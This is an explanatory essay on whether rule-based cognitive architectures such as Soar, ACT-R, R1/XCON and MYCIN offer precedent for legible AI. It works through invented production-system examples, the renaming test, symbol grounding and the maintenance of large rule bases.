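# Human-modeled cognitive architectures as precedent for legible AI

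## What a cognitive architecture is and what it means for one to be legible

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes, meant to resemble those of the human mind, that uses knowledge about particular tasks. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence have built such architectures since the 1970s, usually as programs that hold much of their knowledge as if-then rules. Two of the best known are Soar, which centers on searching for solutions to problems, and ACT-R, which aims mainly to explain psychological data. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares an architecture to a building, whose floors, rooms and doors remain fixed while the furniture and people in it change.

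A person can read the rules of an older cognitive architecture and watch them apply one at a time. This interests people who want AI that humans can inspect and predict, because the strongest AI now comes from end-to-end learned systems, usually neural networks, in which training, not a programmer, sets the path from input to output. The older architectures may show whether humanlike, readable reasoning can compete with these systems.

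### Rules from people thinking aloud

The rules began as descriptions of people. In the 1960s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, gave volunteers puzzles and recorded what they said as they worked. One puzzle was the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) reprints the instructions. The volunteer must say whatever comes to mind, however trivial or indiscreet, and the experimenter says "please talk" if the volunteer is silent for more than a moment.

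A volunteer known as S3 began with the right-hand column, where each D is 5, so T is zero. S3 looked for other T's and found none. S3 then turned to letters that occur more than once, and worked out that R must be odd because two L's plus the carried 1 make an odd number.

From a transcript like this the analyst lists what the person can know at any moment (D equals 5, R is odd) and which operations yield new knowledge, such as working through a column. Then the analyst writes production rules. A production rule is an if-then rule: a program matches its conditions against working memory, and its actions change working memory, which holds the structures that describe the current situation and goals. Put into English, four of the rules for S3 run roughly like this:

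- If a letter has a value, find a column that contains the letter and work through it.
- If the goal is to find one letter's value, find a column that contains that letter and work through it.
- If the goal is to find values for a set of letters, pick one of them and make it the goal.
- If a calculation has just given a letter a value, check that the letter may have it.

Starting from "D is 5", the rules produce T = 0 and a carry of 1, check the zero, search for another T, select R and derive that R is odd. S3 took these steps in the same order.

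This is a good match, but not a strong test, because the analyst wrote the rules by studying the transcript that they reproduce. S3 also went over the second column twice, which the published fragment cannot do without further rules. Waterman and Newell counted predicting a person's behavior among the more remote tasks. The method was also slow, which is one reason they were writing a program to automate it.

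In *Human Problem Solving*, Newell and Simon argue that only a few features of the human processor stay the same across people and tasks. It does one thing at a time. Its elementary steps take tens or hundreds of milliseconds, its short-term memory holds about seven symbols, and it needs 5 or 10 seconds to store a new symbol in long-term memory. The columns, carries and odd numbers, by contrast, are knowledge about this particular task.

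Their evidence includes the order in which people solve the sum. There are 362,880 ways to assign nine digits to nine letters, and a person who tried five a minute would need weeks to try them all. Many people finish within ten minutes, and they fill in the letters in roughly the same sequence. A solver that worked one step at a time, had a small memory, and always took the column with the fewest unknowns would have to use that sequence. A psychologist can therefore learn a little about the solver from the sequence, but much more about the sum.

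In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) later compared the architecture to computer hardware and the knowledge to programs and data. On their account, behavior depends on the goal, the task and the person's knowledge as well as the architecture, and a perfect architecture would not be needed to explain behavior at all. The architecture becomes visible where it falls short, in slowness, slips and forgetting. They add that an architecture's effects are hard to see because the programs running on it hide them. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to inspect such a system. What the system will do depends on the rules somebody has loaded into it, so a person could know every detail of the architecture and still have little idea how the system will behave.

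### A worked example

A production system is a program with three parts: production rules, a working memory, and a cycle that matches the rules and fires them. Here is a small one, invented for illustration, that subtracts one two-digit number from another. It has four rules, in this order:

1. BORROW: if the current column is the units and its top digit is smaller than its bottom digit, add 10 to that top digit and take 1 from the top digit of the tens.
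2. SUBTRACT: if the current column has no answer, take the smaller of its two digits from the larger and write the result as the answer.
3. MOVE: if the current column is the units and it has an answer, make the tens the current column.
4. STOP: if the current column is the tens and it has an answer, halt.

On each cycle, the program compares every rule with working memory. If more than one rule matches, it selects the one highest on the list. It fires that rule, which changes working memory, and then starts over. Choosing among matching rules is called conflict resolution, and other systems do it in other ways. The run for 62 − 38 is shown below, where "6 over 3" means a top digit of 6 and a bottom digit of 3.

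| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule that fires | Current column afterwards | Tens | Units | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | units | 6 over 3 | 2 over 8 | none |
| 1 | BORROW, SUBTRACT | BORROW | units | 5 over 3 | 12 over 8 | none |
| 2 | SUBTRACT | SUBTRACT | units | 5 over 3 | 12 over 8 | units 4 |
| 3 | MOVE | MOVE | tens | 5 over 3 | 12 over 8 | units 4 |
| 4 | SUBTRACT | SUBTRACT | tens | 5 over 3 | 12 over 8 | 24 |
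| 5 | STOP | STOP | tens | 5 over 3 | 12 over 8 | 24 |

No rule calls another. Instead, BORROW leaves working memory in a state that SUBTRACT matches. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, treat this as the basic difference from ordinary programs, in which one piece of code explicitly invokes the next. The program reconsiders everything on every cycle, which takes computing time but lets any rule respond at once to any change. The arrangement also appealed to Simon and Newell as an account of learning. A typical large program may do nothing useful if one routine is disabled, but a person or a program could learn production rules one by one.

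### Three kinds of legibility

The table above is an example of step legibility, which means a person can see which rule or step produced a given decision. Here, SUBTRACT produced the 4 on cycle 2, working on 12 over 8.

Legibility of meaning is a separate property, which requires that a system's symbols stand for what their names suggest. If BORROW were renamed G1 and the units column Q7, the program would run exactly as before and produce an equally complete trace, but a newcomer would struggle to tell that it does arithmetic. Some real models looked like this. Davis and King reproduce the working memory of one of Newell's programs, which contains symbols such as QQ and TT that refer to nothing. Misleading names are worse than meaningless ones. If the labels BORROW and MOVE were swapped, the program would still get 24, but its trace would misinform everyone who read it. Simon and Newell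 saw a related danger in their own vocabulary, since a listener who hears that a program "searches" may picture a little person inside doing the searching.

A system is legible as a whole when a person can predict what all of it will do in new cases and can change it safely. This is the most demanding property, and even four rules can fail to have it. Suppose somebody tidying the list puts SUBTRACT above BORROW. Each rule still reads sensibly, but on the first cycle the program now takes 2 from 8 and writes 6 in the units. It borrows on the second cycle, too late to help, and finishes with 26. Even with the rules in their original order, the program answers 13 for 28 − 35, because no rule covers the case where the bottom number is larger.

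The new order causes trouble because SUBTRACT had an unwritten condition, that no borrowing remains to be done, which the rule's original position supplied. Davis and King call this implicit context. They report that Newell had models of a memory experiment that behaved very differently although they differed only in the order of two rules. They also quote Thomas Moran, who wrote a production system to model how people handle a visualized map, on how fragile such programs can be: "one little slip with a tag and it goes off the track." Covrigaru and Kieras (1987) found most production systems hard to program, partly because conflict resolution and similar features cause obscure interactions between rules. They responded with a system that had simpler rules and more explicit control.

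The fault in the example can be repaired easily by adding the missing condition to SUBTRACT. Anyone can find that fault in a minute when there are only four rules, but they might not be able to find it among thousands.

These properties can also be separated in other ways. If the computer's built-in subtraction replaced the four rules, the steps would be hidden, but anyone who knows arithmetic could still predict every answer. If the system kept its labeled memory of digits and columns but used a trained neural network to fill in the answer, the labels would still be accurate, but no rule would explain the answer.

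*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton 2016) draws similar distinctions for machine learning. It separates simulatability, where a person can take in the entire model at once, from decomposability, where each part has an intuitive explanation. Simulatability is close to legibility of the whole, and decomposability is close to legibility of meaning. Lipton also observes that a model can be huge while any single pass through it stays short, as in a deep decision tree. Nearly the same is true of a big rule base with a clean trace. Lipton concludes that rule-based systems are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Davis and King, working in the field of production systems, had already reached a compatible view. They write that reading the rules tells a person more about what knowledge a production system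 may contain than about how it works.

### What it would take to compete

"Competitive" here refers to performance on the same task, relative to the effort of building the system and the computing it uses. A model that reproduces people's errors in subtraction succeeds as psychology, but that doesn't show it can compete with a calculator. A rule-based program that matches a learned system only after experts have spent years writing its rules isn't competitive in any useful sense either.

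In an example from Davis and King, an ordinary procedure for adding two single-digit numbers takes five short lines, and its loop is easy to see. Donald Waterman's production system for the same task starts with five rules, but one of them tests an odd condition only to make sure that a setup step happens once. By the time it has added 4 and 2, the program has created seven more rules. Davis and King point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because Waterman's program also learns. It stores the sum and can give it in one step next time. Still, the production system is harder to read, even for a task this simple.

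### Why AI safety researchers ask, and what the precedent would have to show

Learned systems acquire abilities that their makers neither design nor foresee, so AI safety researchers ask whether legible systems can compete with them. In 2023 Conjecture, an AI safety company, proposed a research program called Cognitive Emulation, whose systems would reason in humanlike steps that people can follow. They should be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." The systems could still use neural networks, provided that their builders keep the parts they do not understand few and know where they are. Conjecture hopes that people could then predict a system's limits and keep its abilities within the human range. It concedes that this is a slower path to general AI, and its own comparison from chess weakens its case, because AlphaZero, a learned program, is far stronger than Deep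 Blue, which took a great deal of specialized human work. Conjecture withheld most technical details and reported no finished system. The proposal does not cite Soar or ACT-R, though they are among the longest tests of any similar idea.

The argument from precedent is that people have built legible cognitive architectures before, so they can build more powerful ones that are also legible. It depends on four premises, each of which could be false.

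1. The systems were legible. A good trace establishes only step legibility, so evidence for this premise should say which kind it supports.
2. They reasoned like people. Similar answers are weak evidence, because many different processes can lead to the same answer. Similar steps, timing and mistakes are better, especially on data that the modelers had not used to write the rules.
3. They were capable, which means competitive in the sense above, on tasks that somebody needed done.
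4. Their legibility survived growth, as builders added rules or the systems learned new ones.

The premises also have to be true of the same system, and there was early reason to doubt this. Davis and King describe two camps that used production rules for different purposes. Psychologists wanted the smallest set of rules that would reproduce human behavior, including mistakes and forgetting. Builders of expert systems, such as the medical program MYCIN, wanted correct performance and did not mind whether the program worked as a doctor does. Neither camp built a program that combined the psychological models' likeness to people with the expert systems' capability.

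Resembling human thought does not make an architecture legible either. Lipton remarks that humans have none of the forms of transparency he lists, and that people may use different processes to make decisions and to explain them. S3 could say that two L's and a carry make an odd number, but did not say what had suggested looking at the L's. A program that faithfully copied the process behind that choice might be no easier to read than S3 was.

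## 1976: do readable names make a program readable?

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in March 1976, proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is a machine that holds physical patterns, called symbols, and combines them into larger expressions, which its processes create, copy, change and destroy. "Sufficient" meant that people could organize any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. "Necessary" meant that anything with general intelligence, including a person, would prove on analysis to be a symbol system.

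They offered this as an empirical claim that could be false. They supported sufficiency with twenty years of programs, such as chess programs that had progressed from playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. They supported necessity with models of people solving problems aloud. They also argued that no rival theory was as specific as a program, and counted this as evidence. But most of these programs handled only the kind of task their builders had picked, so extending the claim to general intelligence was still an extrapolation.

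Newell and Simon also thought people could inspect programs easily. A researcher could see that a theorem prover searches badly by reading the program alongside a few runs, without building 100 copies for a statistical test. But a symbol's name played no part in their account of meaning. They said an expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Any symbol can designate anything, so a symbol spelled TREE stands for trees only if the program's behavior has some connection with trees.

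### UNDERSTAND and G0034

Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, complained in the same year that programmers were letting names stand in for that connection. He wrote *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976) as an insider proud of the field's willingness to explore weird ideas. In a short appreciation with the same title, Paine (2009) notes that McDermott admits to the mistakes the paper ridicules.

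One of these mistakes is the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what programmers would like their code to do rather than what it does. In the central passage, reprinted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), McDermott writes that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself." He suggests calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The same criticism applies to a data structure called GOAL.

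McDermott also applied the test to stored facts. Programs of the time often kept facts in a semantic network, a set of named nodes joined by named links. One might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). McDermott remarked that the fact "looks much more dubious" if STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073. The essay *Truly Part of You* renames everything, which gives G1071(G1072, G1073), and no reader could tell that this is about happiness. The essay adds that the English names "don't grow back" if you delete them.

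### The renaming test on three rules

Here is an invented program that reads a typed sentence and replies to it. Each rule fires at most once.

| With English names | With random strings |
|---|---|
| UNDERSTAND: if the sentence contains "lost my" and then a word W, record USER-IS-SAD and CAUSE W. | G1: if the sentence contains "lost my" and then a word W, record G4 and G5 W. |
| EMPATHIZE: if memory holds USER-IS-SAD, record GOAL-COMFORT. | G2: if memory holds G4, record G6. |
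| COMFORT: if memory holds GOAL-COMFORT and CAUSE W, print "I am sorry about your W." | G3: if memory holds G6 and G5 W, print "I am sorry about your W." |

For the sentence "I lost my keys", both versions fire their three rules in order and print "I am sorry about your keys."

Renaming preserves structure and step legibility, as it did for the subtraction program in the previous section. Given "I lost my fear of flying", both versions print "I am sorry about your fear", and a reader of either can trace the mistake to the first rule, which picks up whatever word follows "lost my".

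The renaming removes legibility of meaning, but a patient reader can still work out what G4 stands for, because the program records it exactly when the sentence contains "lost my" and another word. That condition isn't sadness, so the English name was never accurate. The subtraction program's names were accurate, and a reader who lost them could recover most of them from the way the rules add 10 to one digit and take 1 from its neighbor. The HAPPINESS node is the least readable of the three, because it has no contents from which a reader could recover a meaning.

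Removing the names can even help a reader predict what the program will do. A reader who sees only G1 knows that the program will print nothing in response to "My dog died," whereas someone who sees UNDERSTAND and EMPATHIZE might expect a kind reply.

The test has to leave the phrase "lost my" in the first rule unchanged, because the phrase must match what people type and changing it would change the program's behavior. This is the only place where the program's symbols depend on anything outside the program.

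### Connecting symbols to the world

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols in a program could have meanings of their own. Harnad defined a symbol system as one that manipulates tokens according to their shapes, under explicit rules, with results that people can interpret systematically. People supply the interpretation, as they do for the words in a book. Harnad compared the system's position to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more characters. Newell and Simon had described a similar arrangement as an advance. When they introduced list processing, which stores information as lists that point to other lists, colleagues kept asking where the data were. The answer was that there were only symbols that designated other symbol structures.

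The usual reply was that a program's symbols get their meaning once somebody connects the program to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that making this connection is nearly the whole problem of cognition. He proposed starting with copies of what reaches the senses, then adding learned detectors for the features that distinguish, say, horses from mules. The name "horse" attaches to a detector's output, and the system can combine such names into new symbols, such as "zebra" for a horse with stripes. Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn the detectors.

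This remedy is awkward for anyone who wants legible AI, because the symbols then get their meaning from a component that nobody wrote and that has no readable rules. But Harnad wanted to model a mind, so the meaning had to belong to the system itself, while a reader needs only a reliable match between symbol and thing. People trust a thermometer's readings because somebody calibrated it, even though the thermometer doesn't understand them. A tester can show a horse detector thousands of horses and mules and count its mistakes, without deciding whether it understands what a horse is.

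### Inputs prepared by hand

Many programs avoided the grounding problem by starting from a description that a person had written. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected that this leaves out a central part of thinking, which is making sense of messy information. One of their targets was BACON, a model of scientific discovery. BACON can find Kepler's third law from the planets' distances from the Sun and their orbital periods, but only after somebody has decided that those two quantities are the ones that matter.

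Another target was the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which finds analogies by aligning two structured descriptions. In a standard example, one description includes two facts: the sun attracts a planet, and the planet revolves around the sun. The other includes the same relations for a nucleus and an electron. SME pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron.

SME finds the same analogy if ATTRACTS is renamed G20 in both descriptions, but that part of the match fails if it is renamed in only one, because SME normally pairs two relations only when they have the same name. So whoever chose one word for both gravity and electrical attraction had already noticed much of the likeness that the program then reported.

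*The Structure-Mapping Engine*, the paper that introduced SME, defends limiting the program to the mapping step of analogy. SME's builders took its success on more than 40 examples as evidence that they had divided analogy up sensibly. Studying one step this way is reasonable, but people wrote most of the early descriptions by hand, so the successes are weak evidence about how SME would do with descriptions that a perceiving system produced for itself.

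Chalmers and colleagues go further and argue that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought even in principle, so no separate module could supply ready-made descriptions. They don't establish this. Their model builds its descriptions while it looks for an analogy, which shows only that a program can combine the two processes. Their narrower complaint is sound, and it counts against the precedent. The person who tidies a program's inputs deserves some of the credit for its ability. They also deserve some for its legibility, since the symbols make sense because that person picked them to suit the case.

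### Wentworth's challenge and the replies

Machine learning has wishful names too. Mitchell applies McDermott's criticism to the word "learning" itself and to tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation". Models beat the human scores on several such tests, and the press reported that computers were getting better than people at reading. But the tests covered only narrow versions of the skills they were named after, and models could pass many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Mitchell's low estimate of AI's abilities is out of date because AI has advanced enormously since 2021, but a test's name is still no evidence of what it measures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the warning for language models, some of which now also write out their reasoning in plain English, and recommends terms that describe only capabilities a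 system has demonstrated.

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used the renaming test to argue against the idea that older kinds of AI are easier to read than neural networks. The post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts with a small causal diagram. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler runs, either can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The mathematics does not use the labels that make the diagram look easy to understand, so the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

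Wentworth takes interpreting a system to mean finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. If a neuron seems to respond to trees, a researcher has to check that it does so reliably. A node labeled "tree" needs exactly the same check. Wentworth suggests that people may be lucky that neural networks are becoming the dominant approach, because the lack of labels at least makes it obvious that people don't know what the parts represent.

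A researcher in program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) replied with examples of decision trees that approximate neural networks, and argued that being able to trace a decision back through such a tree is already a victory. Another participant doubted that anyone could predict what a tree approximating GPT-3, a large language model, would do in new cases without running it. These claims are compatible, because the first is about step legibility and the second is about legibility of the whole. Step legibility is also useful when labels are inaccurate. Someone who wants to stop the program above from expressing regret over a lost fear can find the rule to change, even though USER-IS-SAD has nothing to do with sadness.

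Others objected that engineers ground the symbols in a hand-built model, since they decide how each one connects to the inputs. Wentworth answered that variables in ordinary software also drift from what they are supposed to represent, and that many common bugs are of this kind. But Wentworth conceded that the problem is much worse in automatically generated systems than in hand-built ones of the same size. This concession makes the post's title look too strong. Engineers know where they connected a symbol to an input and can test that connection first, whereas researchers studying a trained network have to find the relevant part before they can test anything.

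Wentworth has a stronger argument when he asks for a fair comparison. Nobody can write a logical model by hand that does everything a large neural network does. If a learning process builds the model, nobody will label its billion nodes, and the advantage of human-assigned symbols disappears. The argument therefore has considerable force against any plan to have a machine learn a huge set of rules for people to read, though little against the few hundred rules that a psychologist wrote for ACT-R.

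Another reply addressed size. A method that solves a problem with 5 unlabeled parts is clearly easier to understand than a deep learning system that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people can understand neither. The commenter proposed a humbler title, saying roughly that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too." A further reply pointed out that knowing a system's structure is useful at any size. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a standard method of inference on an enormous diagram, they would consider that great progress, even if they couldn't read the diagram. Someone who builds a system from such a diagram knows from the start that it works this way.

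A commenter who works on probabilistic programming was more hopeful about large systems, and named the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software. Both are useful and far more readable than a neural network, although no one person understands all of either. But people designed those systems piece by piece and named each part as they went. A skeptic in the same discussion asked who would supply English labels for all the intuitions that a leading physicist uses in mathematics. The program synthesis researcher cited an earlier system of learned programs that had matched the best character-by-character language models of its day but, when asked, did not know of any decision tree methods that had matched the best current models.

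## 1978 to 1990: rule bases too large for their authors to follow

In December 1978 John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, visited Digital Equipment Corporation to hear about a bottleneck in its business. (He is not the Drew McDermott who proposed the renaming test.) Digital let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part would go. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a program for this.

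McDermott's program, R1, which Digital later called XCON, did the job with production rules. Given an order for a VAX-11/780 computer, it added any missing parts and drew diagrams for the technician who would assemble the machine. McDermott recalled in *The Formative Years* (1981) that the first version had about 250 rules and took three months of work. By September 1979, R1 had about 750 rules. Digital then ran it on the 50 most recent orders and had six experts examine the results. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, 10 of them in details finer than the human configurers normally worked out. Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980. R1 was competitive because it did a job somebody needed done and took less than a year of one person's time to build.

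R1 had the same kind of rules as the cognitive architectures, and researchers later rebuilt part of it in Soar, but it was not a model of a person. Its subtasks roughly followed how Digital's experts worked, though McDermott changed them where another arrangement was easier to process. People tended to assume that an order was sound and deal with problems as they came up, whereas R1 used 196 of its rules to look for problems first. R1 is therefore evidence about whether readable rules stay readable as a useful program grows, but not about whether humanlike reasoning can compete.

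### From "quite easy" to 6,200 rules

McDermott (1980), in *R1*, concluded that an expert system written as a production system is "quite easy" to refine and extend. Each rule states the situation in which it applies, so a programmer can add a rule and expect it to fire when that situation arises. When an expert found a mistake in R1's output, McDermott discussed it with them and usually got several new rules from the conversation.

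Two features of R1 helped. Each rule named its subtask, and only rules for the current subtask could fire. When one rule matched all the facts that another matched and more, conflict resolution fired the more specific rule first. Every subtask had a closing rule whose only condition was the subtask itself, so it fired only when nothing more specific matched.

The 1981 article gives an exception to McDermott's reasoning in parentheses. An applicable rule will fire unless a more specific one fires first and changes the situation. One author working on 750 rules could probably keep most such cases in mind. McDermott also thought the task had been a lucky choice, because Digital's PDP-11 computers had more than ten times as many components and the company would probably never have adopted a program that started with them.

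Digital's own engineers then had to take over R1. Most were not experts in AI, and none knew the language it was written in. Polit, who worked at Digital, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that the handover took about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. By then R1 had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. Polit concluded that maintaining an expert system requires specially trained people.

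But training did not solve the problem. By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the program still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change.

The number of changes to XCON isn't evidence against production rules, because Digital kept changing its products and any configuration program would have had to keep up. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that some products at the telephone company AT&T changed almost as fast. The difficulty of each change to XCON does need explaining.

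### A correct rule that breaks a working program

Here is an invented program that fits parts into a computer cabinet. It starts with three rules:

1. PLACE: if any part on the order has no slot, put the first such part in the next free slot.
2. TOTAL: if every part has a slot and the power total is blank, add up the current the parts draw and record the total.
3. UPGRADE: if the power total is more than 10 amps and the cabinet has the 10-amp supply, replace it with the 20-amp supply.

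As in the subtraction program, the highest matching rule on the list fires, and the program stops when no rule matches. The order is for a processor, which draws 6 amps, and a disk controller, which draws 3. PLACE fires twice, TOTAL records 9 amps, and the program correctly keeps the 10-amp supply.

An engineer now points out that a cabinet with two or more parts needs a fan. A programmer adds this at the bottom of the list:

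4. FAN: if two or more parts have slots and there is no fan on the order, add a fan, which draws 2 amps.

| Cycle | Rules that match | Rule that fires | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PLACE | PLACE | The processor goes in slot 1 |
| 2 | PLACE | PLACE | The disk controller goes in slot 2 |
| 3 | TOTAL, FAN | TOTAL | The power total becomes 9 amps |
| 4 | FAN | FAN | The order gains a fan |
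| 5 | PLACE | PLACE | The fan goes in slot 3 |

The program stops with parts that draw 11 amps on a 10-amp supply. The fan rule is correct, and the other three rules haven't changed. Each step is still legible too, because anyone can see that TOTAL recorded 9 amps on cycle 3, which was correct at that point.

FAN doesn't refer to power and TOTAL doesn't refer to fans, but they affect each other through working memory, because FAN adds a part after TOTAL has added up the parts. Conflict resolution determines which rule runs first. If FAN were at the top of the list, the program would add and place the fan, record 11 amps and choose the larger supply. R1's preference for special cases wouldn't determine the order, since neither rule is a special case of the other.

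The fault also depends on the condition that the power total is blank. This condition is there to stop TOTAL from firing forever, not to describe anything electrical, and it works only if no part arrives after TOTAL fires. Nobody wrote that assumption down, and it was true until somebody added FAN.

The programmer could make FAN erase the power total, so that TOTAL fires again, or could make TOTAL wait until the cabinet has any fan it needs. Either change works but puts knowledge about one subject into a rule about another. After a few hundred such repairs, anyone who wanted to know everything the program did about power would also have to read the rules about fans.

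R1's real rules had conditions of this sort from the start. McDermott's 1980 report includes one that assigns a disk drive to a massbus, a channel that connects drives to the processor. Three of its six conditions control timing, and a newcomer who read the rule as a set of facts about disk drives would misunderstand them. One of the three requires that no dual-port drive is still waiting, because dual-port drives must come earlier on the massbus. The other two require that the program already knows how many devices each massbus should support and which cable the drive needs.

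The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. Four rules make 6 pairs, the 772 rules of the 1980 report make about 298,000, and 6,200 make about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, since they belong to different subtasks, but a maintainer has to know which ones do. The trace doesn't help much, because it covers only the interactions that arose while R1 processed one order, which typically took about 1,000 steps.

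### RIME and other repairs

Digital responded with RIME, a new rule-based language in which it began to write XCON's successor. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls XCON's maintenance a "nightmare" and says a major difficulty in large rule-based systems is that nobody has clearly specified what each rule is meant to do. Wright and colleagues add that Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain. The company developed ways to divide the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize in part of the product range.

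Soloway and colleagues assessed whether the new version would be easier to maintain than the old one. Digital was still writing it in 1987, so they could evaluate only its potential, not a record of years of changes. Their paper is better evidence that Digital had a maintenance problem than that RIME permanently solved it.

Yen and colleagues proposed making the control explicit. In their system, CLASP, a rule only calls a named operation, such as displaying a car's status when the driver opens the door. Separate methods describe how to carry it out, for example by warning of low tire pressure or low brake fluid. The operation specifies how to choose among them, so a reader doesn't have to work this out from extra conditions. But Yen and colleagues argue for CLASP's benefits with a simple example, and XCON's problems appeared only at scale.

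AT&T's PROSE, a working system, configured telephone equipment from descriptions of the products and constraints on how they fit together, and it automatically checked these for contradictions. In the cabinet example, a constraint that the parts may not draw more current than the supply provides would have caught the fault regardless of which rule fired first. Wright and colleagues report that checks like this made the product knowledge easier to maintain, and that product experts could readily understand it with a little help, but they don't measure the improvement against a system like XCON.

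Rule-based systems in general were hard to maintain. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes another method for maintaining medium and large rule bases. Earlier builders had given maintenance little thought because they expected a thorough initial analysis to produce a complete model.

### MYCIN's missing reasons

MYCIN was a research expert system that diagnosed infections and recommended drugs, but it never went into regular clinical use. One of its rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under 8. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words in the rule meant but could not see why it was correct. The rule is correct because the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN had no record of this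 reason.

MYCIN did have a WHY command. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, its builders thought that showing doctors the current rule in English would partly justify the question the program had just asked. But Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) that MYCIN could answer only by naming the rule that needed the information and the goal that the rule served. A user who kept asking would get more rules but never the medical reason for one, such as tetracycline's effect on children's teeth.

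A program is harder to change safely when the reasons for its rules are missing. Suppose chemists developed a form of tetracycline that did not settle in bones. A maintainer who knew the reason for the rule would see at once that it needed an exception, but one who had only the rule would have no grounds for keeping or changing it.

Clancey discovered the gap while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules also left out their author's strategy. Some checked that a patient was over 17 before asking about alcoholism, but nothing recorded that the age check was there to avoid a pointless question. MYCIN tried competing rules in the order people had entered them, and this often determined which question it asked first. A student who imitated the program would therefore often be learning an arbitrary order of questions.

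Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why rules they believed and followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. A program that faithfully copied their habits could therefore still lack the reasons. Builders also had a practical motive for leaving the reasons out, because programs that reasoned from first principles took such small steps that they were usually too slow for large problems (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, *Expert Systems*, 1986). The systems people used relied mostly on ready-made tactics.

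Some of the reasons could be restored. One program restated MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. Its explanation for one rule about alcoholism was that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. But somebody had to work out these explanations and add them. Clancey wrote in 1993 that the MYCIN team at first saw rules as "modular and independently changeable" and came to treat the knowledge base "as a coherent whole".

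### Could anyone check a program for a whole mind?

XCON configured computers and did nothing else. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak asked how people would manage a program that did everything a human mind does. Cherniak, in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), estimated that it would have about 3 million elements, give or take a couple of orders of magnitude:

| Kind of element | Rough number |
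|---|---|
| Words and concepts | 100,000 |
| General facts | 100,000 |
| Memories of events | 2,000,000 |
| Goals | 100,000 |
| Patterns for sight, hearing and other senses | 400,000 |
| Movement skills | 200,000 |

The figure for memories is based on a person who learns something new every minute for 70 years, sleeps dreamlessly for a third of that time and forgets nine-tenths of what they learn. Other estimates were similar. Medical AI researchers had suggested that internal medicine alone would need a million facts, and the team behind Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, expected to need 300 programmer-years for the contents of a one-volume encyclopedia.

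Cherniak then argues that none of the usual ways to check a program would work on this one.

- Exhaustive testing takes too long, because the number of combinations explodes. A computer that checked one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton could not, in the age of the universe, check every true-or-false combination of even 140 independent statements.
- A formal proof would be as unmanageable as the program. In 1988 people had produced such proofs only for programs of a few hundred lines or less.
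- Testing a sample requires somebody to decide which situations matter and how often they arise, and this depends on human purposes that nobody can fully specify.

Dividing the program into parts would not fully avoid the problem either, because a mind's beliefs affect one another and a mistake in one can spread to the rest. The program would also have to use shortcuts that are sometimes wrong, because perfect logic is too slow. The tester would then have to decide how much error is acceptable, which is harder to define than correctness.

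A proof's length is much less of an obstacle than it was in 1988, because computers now check proofs far too long for a person to follow, although somebody still has to state what the program ought to do. The 3 million elements also include 2 million memories, and Cherniak deliberately treats stored data and procedures alike. R1's builders had good reason to separate them. During Digital's trial, errors in component descriptions went to one person and errors in the rules to another, and a wrong voltage in a description is usually easier to find than a bad interaction between rules. Even without the memories, about 900,000 elements remain, which is 145 times the number of rules in XCON.

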